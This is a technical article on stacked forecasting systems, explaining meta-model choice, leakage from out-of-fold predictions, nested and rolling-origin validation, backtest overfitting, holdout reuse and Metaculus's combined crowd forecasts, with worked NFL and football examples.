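| Naive Bayes | better on 7, worse on 2 | better on 4, worse on 6 |
| Nearest neighbour | better on 5, worse on 4 | better on 6, worse on 4 |
| Linear regression | better on 5, worse on 2 | better on 9, worse on 0 |

Linear regression on probabilities was the only combination that never did worse. It was the best of eight combinations tested on the same ten datasets, so selection bias could have improved its results. But nine wins and no losses would happen by luck only about 0.2% of the time, and multiplying by eight to account for picking the best of eight raises that to 1.6%.

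The other results show how much a meta-model can increase the error rate even with clean inputs. On a dataset of spoken vowels, the nearest-neighbour base model was wrong 2.6% of the time, the decision tree 22.7% and naive Bayes 51.0%. The linear meta-model had an error rate of 2.5%. It put weights between 0.86 and 1.02 on the nearest-neighbour model and, for all but one vowel, almost nothing on naive Bayes. With naive Bayes as the meta-model, the error rate rose to 7.2%. Ting and Witten suggest that naive Bayes failed because it treats the base models' probabilities as independent evidence, although the base models learned from the same data. They also consider it undesirable for a meta-model to look for interactions between the probabilities, as a decision tree does.

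Ting and Witten also tried a neural network as the meta-model. On a dataset of English pronunciation, it had the same error rate as the linear regression but took 4,790 seconds to train instead of 2.9.

Unlike Breiman, they found that restricting the weights to be non-negative made almost no difference to accuracy. On nine of the ten datasets, the error rates with and without the restriction differed by at most 0.1 percentage points, and on the tenth the restriction lowered the error from 15.8% to 15.2%. Each of their regressions had only three weights, so there may have been little overfitting for the restriction to prevent.

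Stacking performed less well on small datasets. On a dataset of 214 glass samples, its error rate was 28.4%, compared with 22.0% and 23.2% for two methods that combine 50 decision trees by voting. On a dataset of 351 radar readings, it was 9.7%, compared with 6.4% and 7.9%. Ting and Witten attribute this to the poor estimates that cross-validation gives on small samples. The comparison also involved different base models and test splits, so the meta-model may not explain the whole gap.

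The NFL example shows why a simple meta-model suits a small sample. Shrinking the ratings lowers the mean squared error by 6.7, but each coefficient the meta-model estimates adds about 182.2/272 = 0.67. A slope and an intercept together add 1.3, which leaves most of the gain. Ten coefficients add 6.7, which cancels the gain, so a meta-model of that size is better than no correction only if it also captures another pattern in the errors.

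Another safeguard is to shrink the correction itself, so that the system stays close to the base forecast until there is good evidence against it. If the average residual over n matches is r, the forecaster adds only part of it:

correction = r × n/(n + λ)

A larger λ makes the correction smaller. The best value is the variance of a single result divided by the square of the bias the forecaster expects before seeing the data. For a 70% forecast and a typical bias of four percentage points, λ is 0.21/0.04², or about 131. If home teams rated at 70% have won 62% of 50 matches, the correction is 2.2 points instead of 8, and the new forecast is 67.8%. If they have won 62% of 500 matches, the new forecast is 63.7%.

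### What out-of-fold predictions leave unsolved

Out-of-fold predictions can still carry information about the results. Suppose a base model forecasts every game as the average result of its training games, and the forecaster leaves out one game at a time. If the omitted game was a big home win, the average of the others is slightly lower. If it was a heavy defeat, the average is slightly higher. With S as the sum of all n results, the relationship is exact:

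yᵢ = S − (n − 1)ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎

A linear meta-model with a slope of −271 can reproduce all 272 results perfectly from the predictions of a base model with no skill. Cross-validating the meta-model does not expose the problem if it reuses the same base predictions. The line fitted to the other 271 games also passes exactly through the omitted one, because that game's result helped produce all the other predictions. On new games, the base model makes the same forecast every time, so the apparent skill disappears.

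With eight folds instead of 272, the effect is much smaller. The best slope is −7, and the meta-model can explain only about 7/271, or 2.6%, of the variance in the results. Forbidding negative weights removes this leak completely, but more complex base models can leak in ways that this does not block.

*AutoGluon-Tabular* (Erickson, Mueller and colleagues, 2020) describes one way that out-of-fold predictions become slightly too accurate. Some models, including neural networks, train in many rounds, and the software stops training when the score on the held-out fold no longer improves. The model never trains directly on the held-out cases, but the software chooses the stopping point that scores best on them and then predicts those same cases, which introduces a mild selection bias.

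AutoGluon puts a second layer of models on top of the first and can add more. Each of these models takes the original data and the predictions of the layer below as inputs. Erickson and colleagues warn that a model trained on slightly overfitted predictions may overfit more aggressively itself, and that each further layer can amplify the problem. A base model that uses early stopping would also look better than an equally good one that does not, so it could receive too much weight.

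Erickson and colleagues addressed this with repeated bagging. AutoGluon randomly divides the data into folds several times and averages the out-of-fold predictions for each case, so the chance effects of any one division partly cancel out. They found this especially useful on small datasets, where each fold has few cases. Averaging reduces the contamination, but every repetition still uses the held-out results to decide when to stop training.

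In a test on 39 datasets, dropping the repetitions raised AutoGluon's average loss from 0.166 to 0.220, on a scale where 0 is the best version tested on each dataset and 1 is the worst. AutoGluon's current documentation page, *TabularPredictor.fit*, now recommends more repetitions only as a last resort, because other uses of the computing time improve accuracy more. It also recommends five to ten folds and warns that more can worsen overfitting. That would fit the example of the average, where the leak is largest when each fold contains a single game.

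Repeated bagging did not completely solve the problem. The developers now use the term "stacked overfitting" for cases in which stacking fails badly on new data and the validation scores are unreliable. AutoGluon's release notes for late 2023, *Version 1.0.0*, describe a new check called dynamic stacking. By default, the software sets aside one ninth of the data and trains a trial system on the remaining data, using a quarter of the available time. If the predictions for the cases it set aside show stacked overfitting, it turns stacking off before training the final system on all the data.

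This check works because the cases set aside were not used to train any layer. It has a drawback, and the developers advise turning it off when users know that stacked overfitting does not affect their data. It is also weak on small samples. With 272 games, for example, the trial run would have only about 30 to test on.

An example in the same documentation learns the weights only if the dataset has more than 100 rows. Otherwise, it gives each of the two base models a fixed weight of 0.5.

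### Information the base model does not pass on

Even a perfectly trained meta-model cannot recover information missing from its inputs. Suppose a football model gives the home team a 70% chance of winning in each of two matches, but the true chance is 60% in one, where the home team's best striker is injured, and 80% in the other. If the meta-model receives only the two 70% forecasts, it has to treat the matches alike, and however much past data it is trained on, it can do no better than leave both at 70%. The average expected Brier score is then 0.21, while a forecaster who knew about the injury could achieve 0.20.

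Ting and Witten's experiment shows the same loss. On their largest dataset, of 20,000 cases, the best single base model had an error rate of 25.0%. A linear meta-model given only the category each base model had chosen had an error rate of 23.2%, and one also given the probabilities had an error rate of 20.7%. Discarding the probabilities therefore removed more than half of the improvement.

AutoGluon's higher layers see the original data as well as the base predictions, so they can use details that the base models missed. In the football example, such a meta-model could learn about the striker. But every extra input also gives the meta-model more noise to fit, so this design suits large datasets better than a single season of games.

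### How well stacking works in practice

Stacking has done well in many tests where the meta-model had enough data and trained on out-of-fold predictions. Erickson and colleagues compared AutoGluon with five other automated systems on 50 datasets, giving each system four hours to train. AutoGluon made the most accurate predictions on 23 of 39 datasets from a public benchmark and on 7 of 11 from Kaggle competitions. Kaggle kept the test answers secret and scored the entries itself, so the researchers could not tune AutoGluon to those answers. In the seven competitions where every system ran successfully, AutoGluon beat 70% of the competing teams on average.

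The systems differed in many ways, so stacking alone does not explain these wins. A more direct test removed parts of AutoGluon one after another. Without repeated bagging, the average loss was 0.220, and removing the extra layer of stacking as well raised it to 0.524. Even after four hours of training, the version without the extra layer usually did not beat the full version after one hour.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the software has changed a great deal. Version 1.0 beat its predecessor on 75% of tasks, but it introduced both dynamic stacking and a new set of base models, so the release notes do not show how much dynamic stacking contributed. AutoGluon's *What's New* describes an option added in version 1.4 as the largest single improvement in the software's history. That improvement came from new base models, including several pretrained on other datasets.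 Improving the base models can evidently help more than improving the method of combining their forecasts.

*Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting*, by Bosch, Shchur and colleagues (2025), is the most extensive comparison of meta-models for time series. They tested 33 ways of combining 11 base models on 50 datasets, which contained about 90,000 series. For each series, they trained the meta-models on out-of-fold predictions for five successive periods and kept a final period for testing. The table shows the average error of the best method of each type, relative to the median of the 11 base forecasts. The first results column is for forecasts of a full range of outcomes, and the second is for single-number forecasts.

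| Method | Range of outcomes | Single number |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the base forecasts | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Best single base model in validation | 1.001 | 1.026 |
| Weights based on past accuracy | 0.963 | 0.989 |
| Greedy selection | 0.952 | 0.975 |
| Linear meta-model | 0.947 | 0.975 |
| Nonlinear meta-model | 1.011 | 1.033 |
| Multi-layer stack | 0.945 | 0.954 |

Greedy selection builds a weighted average step by step, each time adding the base model that most improves the validation score. It can add the same model repeatedly, so a model added three times out of ten gets a weight of 0.3. The weights are never negative and always sum to one. This simple method performed almost as well as the linear meta-models, and both clearly beat the median.

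On average, the nonlinear meta-models did slightly worse than the median, although they trained on the same out-of-fold predictions. But one of them was the most accurate method on a few datasets. The nonlinear models also improved the most when Bosch and colleagues increased the number of training periods, which suggests that they had too little data for their flexibility.

The multi-layer stack trains several meta-models and then combines them by greedy selection. It had the lowest average error in both columns and was the most accurate method in the table on 20 of the 50 datasets for ranges and 17 for single numbers. But for ranges, its advantage over the best linear meta-model was tiny, and it took a median of 721 seconds to train, compared with 11 for the linear one. It also tended to do poorly on 11 datasets where the individual meta-models varied widely in accuracy. Bosch and colleagues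 suspect that its top layer, which learned from only one period, needed more data.

The table somewhat favors the linear meta-models, because Bosch and colleagues chose the best method of each type by its results on the test data, from 18 linear methods but only two simple averages. They also ran each method with a single random seed. Selection bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap of about 5% between the best linear method and the median for ranges, since each score is an average over 50 datasets, but the true gap may be smaller.

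The series within a dataset can share weights, so these meta-models had far more training data than a forecaster with one season of games. But picking the single best base model worked best when Bosch and colleagues used only the most recent validation period, which suggests that the base models' older results predicted their test-period performance less well.

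## Validation experiments: what holdout tests and nested validation detect

On real data, nobody knows a forecasting system's true accuracy, so it is hard to notice when a validation method overstates it. With random or simulated data, the researcher knows it in advance. If a validation method shows skill on pure noise, the size of that skill measures the method's error.

### Tuning on pure noise

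In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) simulated medical studies that classify tissue samples by gene activity. Each dataset had 40 samples, 20 from each of two classes, with 6,000 gene measurements per sample. The measurements were random numbers unrelated to the classes, so any classifier would be wrong half the time on new samples.

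Varma and Simon tuned two classifiers on at least 1,000 such datasets. Shrunken centroids moves the average of each class towards the overall average, then assigns a sample to the class with the nearer average. It has one setting to tune. The support vector machine, which draws a boundary between the classes, had two. For each dataset, they used cross-validation to estimate the error at many settings and kept the setting with the lowest estimate.

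| Classifier | Mean cross-validation error at the best setting | Mean error on 20,000 new samples | Datasets with an estimate below 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | 37.8% | 50.0% | 18.5% |
| Support vector machine | 41.7% | 50.0% | 22.2% |

The last figure comes from the paper's table of results, although its abstract gives 38%.

No model in these cross-validations was trained on the cases it predicted, so the bias came entirely from reporting the lowest of many estimates. Picking the best of 20 useless betting rules made that rule look profitable in the same way.

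Varma and Simon then moved the tuning inside an outer loop. They left out one sample, tuned shrunken centroids on the other 39, predicted the missing sample, and repeated this for all 40. The mean error was 54.2%, which is slightly too pessimistic. A likely cause is that the omitted sample's class always has 19 members left in the training set while the other class has 20, which tilts the classifier towards the wrong answer. The leave-one-out effect in the previous section is similar but has the opposite sign. Varma and Simon instead attribute the excess error to training on 39 samples rather than 40, but the size of the training set makes no difference on pure noise.

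In a second test, ten of the 6,000 genes differed between the classes. Nested validation estimated the support vector machine's error at 35.3%, and the true error was 32.0%. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* extended the noise experiment to other sample sizes. Nested validation and a simple holdout gave chance-level results at every size, while methods that mixed training and test data gave results that were too optimistic.

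### Overfitting the selection score

Selecting a model based on noise in its validation error can also make the chosen model worse. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, drew 1,000 samples of 64 cases from a known distribution. On each sample, they tuned a flexible classifier step by step to lower its four-fold cross-validation error. The average true error also fell at first, but it began to rise after about 30 to 40 steps while the cross-validation error kept falling. A forecaster with real data would see only the cross-validation error and would keep tuning.

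They also compared two versions of the classifier on 13 standard datasets, one with a single scale setting for all inputs and one with a separate setting for each. The second, more flexible version includes the first as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. Yet on eight of the datasets it had a lower cross-validated error and a higher error rate on test data than the simpler version. On one of these, a heart disease dataset with 13 inputs, the extra settings lowered the cross-validated squared error from 42.6 to 37.0 but raised the error rate on test data from 16.7% to 22.8%. The simpler version was significantly better on most of the datasets, and the flexible version was significantly better only on the one with the largest training set.

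Cawley and Talbot also measured the bias from tuning on all the data before cross-validating. With just two settings to tune, the reported error was too low on all 13 datasets, by an average of 0.28 percentage points. That is far less than the 12.2 points for shrunken centroids in Varma and Simon's experiment, which had only 40 samples and thousands of inputs. The bias in Cawley and Talbot's tests can still change a conclusion. On a breast cancer dataset, it was 1.2 points, while three rival classifiers differed by only 0.2 points in an unbiased test.

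### Nested validation for a stacked system

In a stacked system, the choice of meta-model plays the same part as these settings. Nested validation therefore has to repeat that choice, along with everything else that learns from outcomes, inside each outer split. The procedure is as follows:

1. Set aside a final holdout.
2. Divide the remaining data into an outer training set and an outer test set.
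3. Within the outer training set, make out-of-fold base predictions.
4. Fit each candidate meta-model to some of these predictions, score it on the others, and choose the best candidate.
5. Refit the chosen meta-model to all the out-of-fold predictions, and refit the base model to the whole outer training set.
6. Forecast the outer test set with and without the correction, and record both scores.
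7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for the other outer splits and average the scores.
8. Apply steps 3 to 5 to all the data outside the holdout, and score the resulting system on the holdout once.

*Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* points out that Varma and Simon's nested method is the same as one the statistician Mervyn Stone defined in 1974. Domijan (2024), in *What is to Be Gained by Ensemble Models in Analysis of Spectroscopic Data?*, gives a version for stacking and uses it to predict milk properties from infrared measurements. That study used 50 random splits and produced the out-of-fold predictions by ten-fold cross-validation within each training set.

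Data from sports seasons must be split in time order. Suppose a forecaster has ten seasons of 272 games and sets aside season 10. To test the system on season 7, the forecaster first trains copies of the base model on seasons 1–3, 1–4 and 1–5, and uses them to forecast seasons 4, 5 and 6. The forecaster then tests each candidate meta-model twice, first fitting it to the season 4 forecasts and scoring it on season 5, then fitting it to the forecasts for seasons 4–5 and scoring it on season 6. The forecaster refits the candidate with the best average score to the forecasts for seasons 4–6. Finally, the forecaster retrains the base model on seasons 1–6, forecasts season 7 and applies the meta-model's correction.

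| Season to forecast | Base predictions used to fit the meta-model | Seasons used to choose the meta-model | Base model trained on | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | seasons 4–6 | 5–6 | 1–6 | outer score |
| 8 | seasons 4–7 | 5–7 | 1–7 | outer score |
| 9 | seasons 4–8 | 5–8 | 1–8 | outer score |
| 10 | seasons 4–9 | 5–9 | 1–9 | final holdout test |

The winning meta-model may differ from row to row, so the outer score measures the whole procedure, including how it selects a meta-model, rather than any one meta-model.

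Time order also reduces computation. The base model trained on seasons 1–6 forecasts season 7 for the first outer test, and the same forecasts later help train the meta-model for season 8. The whole table requires seven base-model fits, while ten random outer folds with ten inner folds each would require 110, not counting the final refit.

### What leaks when a step is skipped

Each shortcut has a different effect, and the outer score exposes only one of them.

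| Shortcut | Effect | First data that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Training the meta-model on in-sample base predictions | The meta-model learns from residuals that are too small | Seasons 7–9 |
| Choosing the meta-model by its score on seasons 7–9 | Selection bias inflates that score | Season 10 |
| Choosing the base model's inputs or settings on all nine seasons | Results from seasons 7–9 influence the forecasts for those seasons | Season 10 |
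| Using random folds instead of time order | Later seasons help to forecast earlier ones | Season 10 |
| Changing the system after scoring it on season 10 | Season 10 becomes part of the selection | Season 11 |
| Using an input that contains later information in every season | The system has an advantage it will not have in use | Live forecasts |

The first shortcut makes the system worse but leaves the score accurate. If the forecaster trains the meta-model on contaminated predictions but keeps the outer test seasons separate, the correction scores badly. The next three shortcuts make the system score better than it should.

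A holdout test cannot detect leaked future data if the holdout contains the same leak. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, demonstrated this by giving a share-trading strategy access to the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its volatility, was 34.7 in the design years and 51.5 in the held-out years. Buying and holding the same shares gave ratios of 1.15 and 0.60. The leaking strategy also got the highest possible score on a test that allows for the number of strategies tried. Gencay suggests treating any two-digit Sharpe ratio as a sign of leakage, but a smaller leak would not stand out this way. To find one, the forecaster has to check when each input became available.

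### Rolling origins, purging and embargo

The ten-season example is a rolling-origin evaluation in which the origin, the date of the forecast, moves forward one season at a time. The origin could also move weekly, so that the forecaster trains on everything through week 5, forecasts week 6, adds that week's results to the training data, and forecasts week 7. Weekly steps suit a system that will be updated weekly in use, while yearly steps suit one that stays fixed all season.

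The training data can grow with each step or cover a window of fixed length, which drops the oldest season as it adds a new one. Comparing the two is a check for nonstationarity, because a three-season window should do better only if the harm from including older seasons outweighs the benefit of more data.

Scoring each season separately can also reveal a possible decline that random folds would hide. Suppose a correction improves the Brier score by 0.010 in season 7 and 0.004 in season 8, then worsens it by 0.005 in season 9. Random folds would show only the average gain of 0.003, although three seasons are too few to establish a trend.

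Because the tests follow time order, no one can test the system on the earliest seasons. The first outer test also uses only six seasons of training data, while the final system will have nine, so the outer score may be slightly too pessimistic.

When outcomes take time to resolve, the periods that determine them can overlap. Suppose that after each round of a football league, a model forecasts whether a team will win at least three of its next five matches. The outcome forecast after round 19 depends on rounds 20 to 24, and the one forecast after round 20 depends on rounds 21 to 25. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the two sets share four match results.

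Purging removes training cases whose outcomes overlap with those in the test set. If testing starts with the forecast made after round 20, purging removes the forecasts made after rounds 16 to 19. The forecast made after round 15 can stay because its five matches end with round 20. In a rolling-origin evaluation, this means training only on outcomes known at the time of the forecast. In a stacked system, the rule applies to every copy of the base model and to the meta-model.

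Some forms of cross-validation also train on data from after the test period. If the test forecasts run from round 20 to round 24, their outcomes extend to round 29, so the forecaster also has to purge the forecasts made after rounds 25 to 28. If the model's inputs include a team's last three results, the forecasts made after rounds 29 to 31 still contain results that the model has to predict in the test, and an embargo of three rounds removes those forecasts too. An evaluation that never trains on later data does not need an embargo.

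### Comparing with the uncorrected base model

The outer loop scores the corrected system, but that score alone does not show whether the correction helped. Langaas (2023), in the lecture notes *MA8701 Advanced methods in statistical inference and learning*, recommends checking whether a stack does at least as well as each of its base models. In an example predicting whether house prices in 150 districts around Boston exceed a threshold, the stack had a mean squared error of 0.0770, while one of its base models, a random forest, had an error of 0.0740 alone. Each score had a standard error of about 0.012, which is not the standard error of the difference between them.

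The forecaster can find that by comparing the two forecasts case by case. If f is the base forecast, g is the corrected forecast and y is the outcome, the gain on case i is:

dᵢ = (fᵢ − yᵢ)² − (gᵢ − yᵢ)²

The average of these gains is the improvement in the Brier score. If the cases are independent, its standard error is the standard deviation of the gains divided by √n.

Suppose the base model rates every home team at 70%, the correction lowers this to 62%, and 62% is exactly right. The average gain is 0.0064. Over the 816 games of seasons 7 to 9, its standard error is 0.0027, so the gain is 2.4 standard errors above zero. Treating the two scores as separate samples would give a standard error of 0.0079, and the same gain would look like noise. Pairing the scores game by game gives a smaller standard error because both forecasts are scored on the same results, so most of the chance variation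 cancels out.

On the 272 games of season 10, the paired standard error is 0.0047. A perfect correction of eight percentage points would appear harmful in that season about 9% of the time, so one disappointing holdout season is weak evidence against a correction. If games in the same week tend to have similar errors, the forecaster can average the gains within each week and calculate the standard error from those averages.

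The choice of benchmark matters too. In one of Gencay's tests, a portfolio with random weights gained 23% over nine held-out years, which would look like skill without a comparison. Gencay's own trading system for gold lost 13% over those nine years, while holding gold gained 257%. In a paired test, the chance of such a gap was less than 0.1% if the two were equally good.

### Rerunning the system on shuffled outcomes

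A forecaster can recreate Varma and Simon's noise experiment with real data by randomly reassigning the results among the games within each season, then rerunning the whole system, from training the base model to choosing the meta-model. The shuffled data keep the same inputs and share of home wins, but the inputs no longer help predict the results.

When results are shuffled, the corrected system should be compared with a constant forecast rather than with the uncorrected base model. A ratings model trained on shuffled results gives extreme forecasts based on noise, and a meta-model improves them by shrinking them towards the average. If home teams win 55% of games, a constant forecast of 55% has a Brier score of 0.2475, and no system without a leak can beat that on average. If the corrected system does so over many shuffles, some step is using outcomes it should not have.

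A test that shuffles past results works only if the forecaster then recalculates every input that depends on them. If a table of past data contains a column computed from the real final standings and that column isn't recalculated, shuffling breaks its link to the outcomes, so the test misses a leak that is still in the system.

The same reruns can provide a significance test. If the real system scores better than all of 99 shuffled versions, the p-value is 1/100. But this tests only whether the system has any skill, so a good base model with a useless correction would pass.

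To test the correction, the forecaster can simulate new results from the base model's out-of-fold forecasts. If the model gives the home team a 70% chance, the simulated home team wins with probability 0.7. The base model's probabilities are exactly right in these simulated seasons, so there is nothing to correct. The forecaster then fits and chooses the meta-model again on many sets of simulated seasons, which shows how large a gain this process can produce by luck. If the correction is real, its gain on the actual results should exceed nearly all of the simulated gains.

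### The probability of backtest overfitting

In finance, a backtest simulates how a strategy would have performed in the past. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) proposed a way to measure whether choosing the best backtest is likely to help. Under its definition, a search overfits if the candidate that did best on one part of the data tends to finish in the bottom half of all candidates on the rest.

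The 20 useless betting rules from the NFL example show how the method works:

1. Record the result of every rule in every game, in a table with 272 rows and 20 columns.
2. Divide the rows, in time order, into 16 blocks of 17 games.
3. Choose eight blocks as the in-sample half and use the other eight as the out-of-sample half. There are 12,870 ways to do this (the paper misprints the number as 12,780).
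4. For each split, find the rule with the best in-sample record.
5. Rank all 20 rules on the other half, from 1 for the worst to 20 for the best, and divide the winner's rank by 21 to get its relative rank, ω.
6. Calculate the logit, λ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)), which is positive if the winner finished in the top half and negative if it finished in the bottom half.
7. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which λ is zero or less.

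If the winner ranks 15th, ω is 15/21 and λ is 0.92. If it ranks 10th, ω is 10/21 and λ is −0.10, so the split counts as overfitting.

For independent, useless rules, the probability of backtest overfitting averages 50% over many datasets, because success in one half of the data doesn't predict success in the other. Bailey and colleagues report values close to 100% in their worst case because they adjusted each of 100 random return series to average exactly zero over the full period, so a strategy that gained in one half had to lose in the other. When they gave one of the 100 strategies a Sharpe ratio of 1, the probability was between 70% and 80%. With a Sharpe ratio of 2, it was between 10% and 20%.

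In a more realistic example, Bailey and colleagues searched 8,800 rules for trading on certain days of the month. On 1,000 days of random prices, the best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and the method gave a probability of 55%. When they added a real effect in the first five days of each month, the best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54 and the probability fell to 13%. The method distinguished two backtests with similar Sharpe ratios, but the customary limit they suggest, 5%, would have rejected the real effect as well.

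The number of splits makes the result look more precise than it is. The paper gives a standard error below half a percentage point, which treats thousands of splits as independent even though they all rearrange the same 16 blocks. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) makes a related criticism, that the out-of-sample sets are highly correlated. Many splits also use later blocks to choose a rule and earlier ones to test it, so the method cannot replace a rolling-origin evaluation.

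A measure based on ranks also depends on the other candidates. If all the rules are equally good, the estimated probability of overfitting is high even though any choice would be fine. If most are bad, a mediocre rule can easily stay in the top half, so the probability is low. This happened in one of Gencay's experiments, which recorded 102 trials of trading strategies proposed by a language model. The probability of overfitting was only 1%, but the winner's Sharpe ratio fell from 1.69 in the design years to 0.18 in the next four. The winner earned 4.7% over those four years, compared with 40.8% for buying and holding. In another of Gencay's searches, the probability was 80%, and the winner's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.37 to −0.23.

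### How a holdout wears out

Bailey and colleagues developed their method partly because they distrust holdout tests. They argue that a researcher usually knows how markets behaved in the held-out years, that different holdouts can lead to different conclusions, and that samples of fewer than 1,000 observations are too small to divide. They also object that a holdout test doesn't adjust for the number of strategies the researcher tried. That last objection is too strong if the researcher chooses one system before using the holdout and scores only that system on it, because the score is then unbiased however many candidates there were. The number of trials matters once the researcher consults the holdout more than once.

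Reusing a holdout repeatedly can inflate measured accuracy far more than picking the best of many candidates. Suppose a forecaster has 100 useless, unrelated betting rules and learns only whether each one was right more than half the time on a 272-game holdout. The forecaster reverses the rest, then bets on each game according to a majority vote of all 100. The rules now average about 52.4% correct on the holdout, and the vote combines these small advantages. It is right in about 69% of the holdout games and 50% of new ones. The best single rule would have reached only 57.6% on the holdout.

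*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposes a way to limit this damage. The analyst never sees the holdout and submits each model to an algorithm that compares its training and holdout scores. The algorithm returns the training score unless the two differ by more than a threshold, in which case it returns the holdout score with random noise added. Each answer therefore reveals little about the cases in the holdout. The method needs a large holdout, because with a few hundred games the sampling error is already bigger than most useful corrections.

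Reusing a holdout set may do less harm in practice than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Entrants could repeatedly check their models against one part of the test data, but the final ranking used another part that they could not see. Scores on the two parts usually agreed closely, with little evidence of substantial overfitting.

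The size of the test data probably explains some of this. If the holdout had 10,000 games instead of 272, the majority vote of 100 useless rules would be right on only about 53% of them. Competitors also try to build good models rather than extract information from the scoring system, and their models often make similar errors. The Kaggle results are therefore reassuring for large test sets but provide little evidence about a single season of games.

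### Whether nesting is always necessary

*Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (Wainer and Cawley, 2018) argues that forecasters can often choose a model without nesting. Cawley also co-wrote the 2010 paper on overfitting the selection score. Wainer and Cawley compared nested validation with what they call flat cross-validation, which uses the same scores to tune each model and to choose between models. They used 115 two-class datasets and 12 types of classifier.

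The two methods chose the same classifier 62% of the time, compared with 8% for a random choice. Among the three strongest classifier types, they agreed 71% of the time. When they disagreed, the difference in accuracy was usually smaller than the error in the nested estimate, so it had little practical importance.

Wainer and Cawley limit this conclusion to classifiers with few settings, since the ones they tested had one to three. They also warn that flat scores overestimate accuracy and can distort a full ranking. Gradient boosting, which had the most settings of the three strongest types, ranked first by the flat scores and third by the nested ones.

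This limit matters for stacked systems because flat validation favours a correction over no correction. The uncorrected forecast has no second layer to tune, so tuning that layer inflates only the corrected forecast's score. This bias is larger if the forecaster has tried many versions of the correction. In a choice between ten similar meta-models, flat validation inflates all their scores by about the same amount, so their ranking may not change. Nested validation is therefore most useful for deciding whether to use a correction at all.

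### What the error bars leave out

Nesting removes the bias from selection but not the other limits of cross-validation. For ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, Bates and colleagues proved that once the inputs are fixed, the cross-validation score is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. This is because the score depends only on the residuals, which in this setting are independent of the fitted coefficients that determine the true error. If noise gives a correction unusually bad coefficients, cross-validation will not show it. A holdout test of the finished system does measure that system's error, provided nobody refits it afterwards.

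The usual error bars also wrongly treat the errors on different cases as independent. In cross-validation, each case helps to train the models that predict the others. In the example with 90 cases and 1,000 inputs, Bates and colleagues found that the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. Their remedy is also called nested cross-validation, but it repeats cross-validation on subsets of the data to estimate how much the score varies, not to choose a model. They recommend running it many times and averaging the results, which is slow. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) aims to speed it up for one family of models.

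The factor of 1.6 comes from that example and would differ for other data. If it applied to the 816 outer games, the standard error of the paired gain would rise from 0.0027 to 0.0044, and the gain from perfectly correcting 70% to 62% would be only 1.5 standard errors above zero.

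## Crowd forecasts: the Metaculus algorithm and the practice of extremizing

The base models in a stacked prediction system can be people. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks its users for the probability of future events, such as US unemployment staying above 5% until a certain month, and combines their answers. For several years it published two combined forecasts for the same questions, one from a fixed formula and one from a meta-model that learned from past results. Comparing their scores shows what the learning added.

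### Two forecasts from the same crowd

The simpler forecast, the Community Prediction, is a median that favours recent forecasts. It uses only each user's latest forecast and numbers them from 1 for the oldest to N for the newest. Forecast n gets a weight proportional to:

w(n) = e^√n

With 100 forecasters, the newest forecast has about 19 times the weight of the 50th, and the newest 12 have about half the total weight. The crowd's forecast can therefore react to news, while the median limits the effect of any one extreme opinion. Metaculus does not refit this formula to outcomes, so it has little opportunity to overfit.

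The Metaculus Prediction was the meta-model. It gave more weight to users with better track records, then recalibrated the result by pushing it towards 0% or 100%. Track records were measured by a reputation score, which started at −0.5 for new users and rose or fell as each question resolved, depending on how well they had done relative to everyone else.

Past accuracy is less useful for choosing forecasters than one might expect. A Metaculus employee tested groups of the 5 to 30 users who had the best reputations before each question opened, combining their forecasts using the Community Prediction's formula. The best five did worse than the combined forecast of all other users. The best 30 beat the others only on questions with fewer than about 200 forecasters, and no small group clearly beat the full crowd. The Metaculus Prediction, which adjusted everyone's weight instead of excluding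 anyone, beat the full crowd in most of these comparisons.

### The claimed 24% advantage

A post on an online forum made the much stronger claim that from 2015 to 2021 the Metaculus Prediction had outperformed the community median by 24% on binary (yes-or-no) questions and by 9% on continuous questions, which ask for a number or a date. A commenter recalculated the scores and found no advantage close to 24%.

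The post's author explained that the figures came from a different forecast, which Metaculus called a "postdiction": what the current algorithm would have predicted if it and its calibration data had existed when the question closed. The calibration data came from all other questions, including ones that resolved later. On 885 binary questions, the postdiction's average log score was 0.519, which is 1.24 times the community's 0.419. Higher is better on this version of the score.

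Like leave-one-out cross-validation, this method keeps each question's own answer out of its forecast but ignores time order. A forecast for a 2016 question could use a correction based on how the crowd behaved in 2021. Metaculus may also have designed the current algorithm partly around what worked on these same questions.

Expressing the advantage as a percentage adds to the confusion, because a log score has no natural zero. Adding 1 to both scores would leave the difference at 0.100 but reduce the percentage advantage from 24% to 7%.

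The commenter's figures for the actual Metaculus Prediction were much less impressive. The table gives Brier scores on binary questions when each question resolved, when it closed to new forecasts, and averaged over the whole time it was open.

| Questions | When measured | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | At resolution | 0.121 | 0.116 |
| All | At closing | 0.123 | 0.116 |
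| All | All times | 0.153 | 0.146 |
| From July 2018 | At resolution | 0.107 | 0.108 |
| From July 2018 | At closing | 0.105 | 0.113 |
| From July 2018 | All times | 0.147 | 0.156 |

Metaculus introduced the algorithm in June 2017. Over the full record, it improved the score at resolution by about 4%. From July 2018 on, it did worse than the community on all three measures, so its overall lead came entirely from earlier questions.

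On continuous questions, the gain persisted. The Metaculus Prediction's average log score at resolution was 2.32 over the full record, compared with 2.26 for the community, and 2.35 from July 2018, compared with 2.28. Both advantages are about 3%, again well below the claimed figure.

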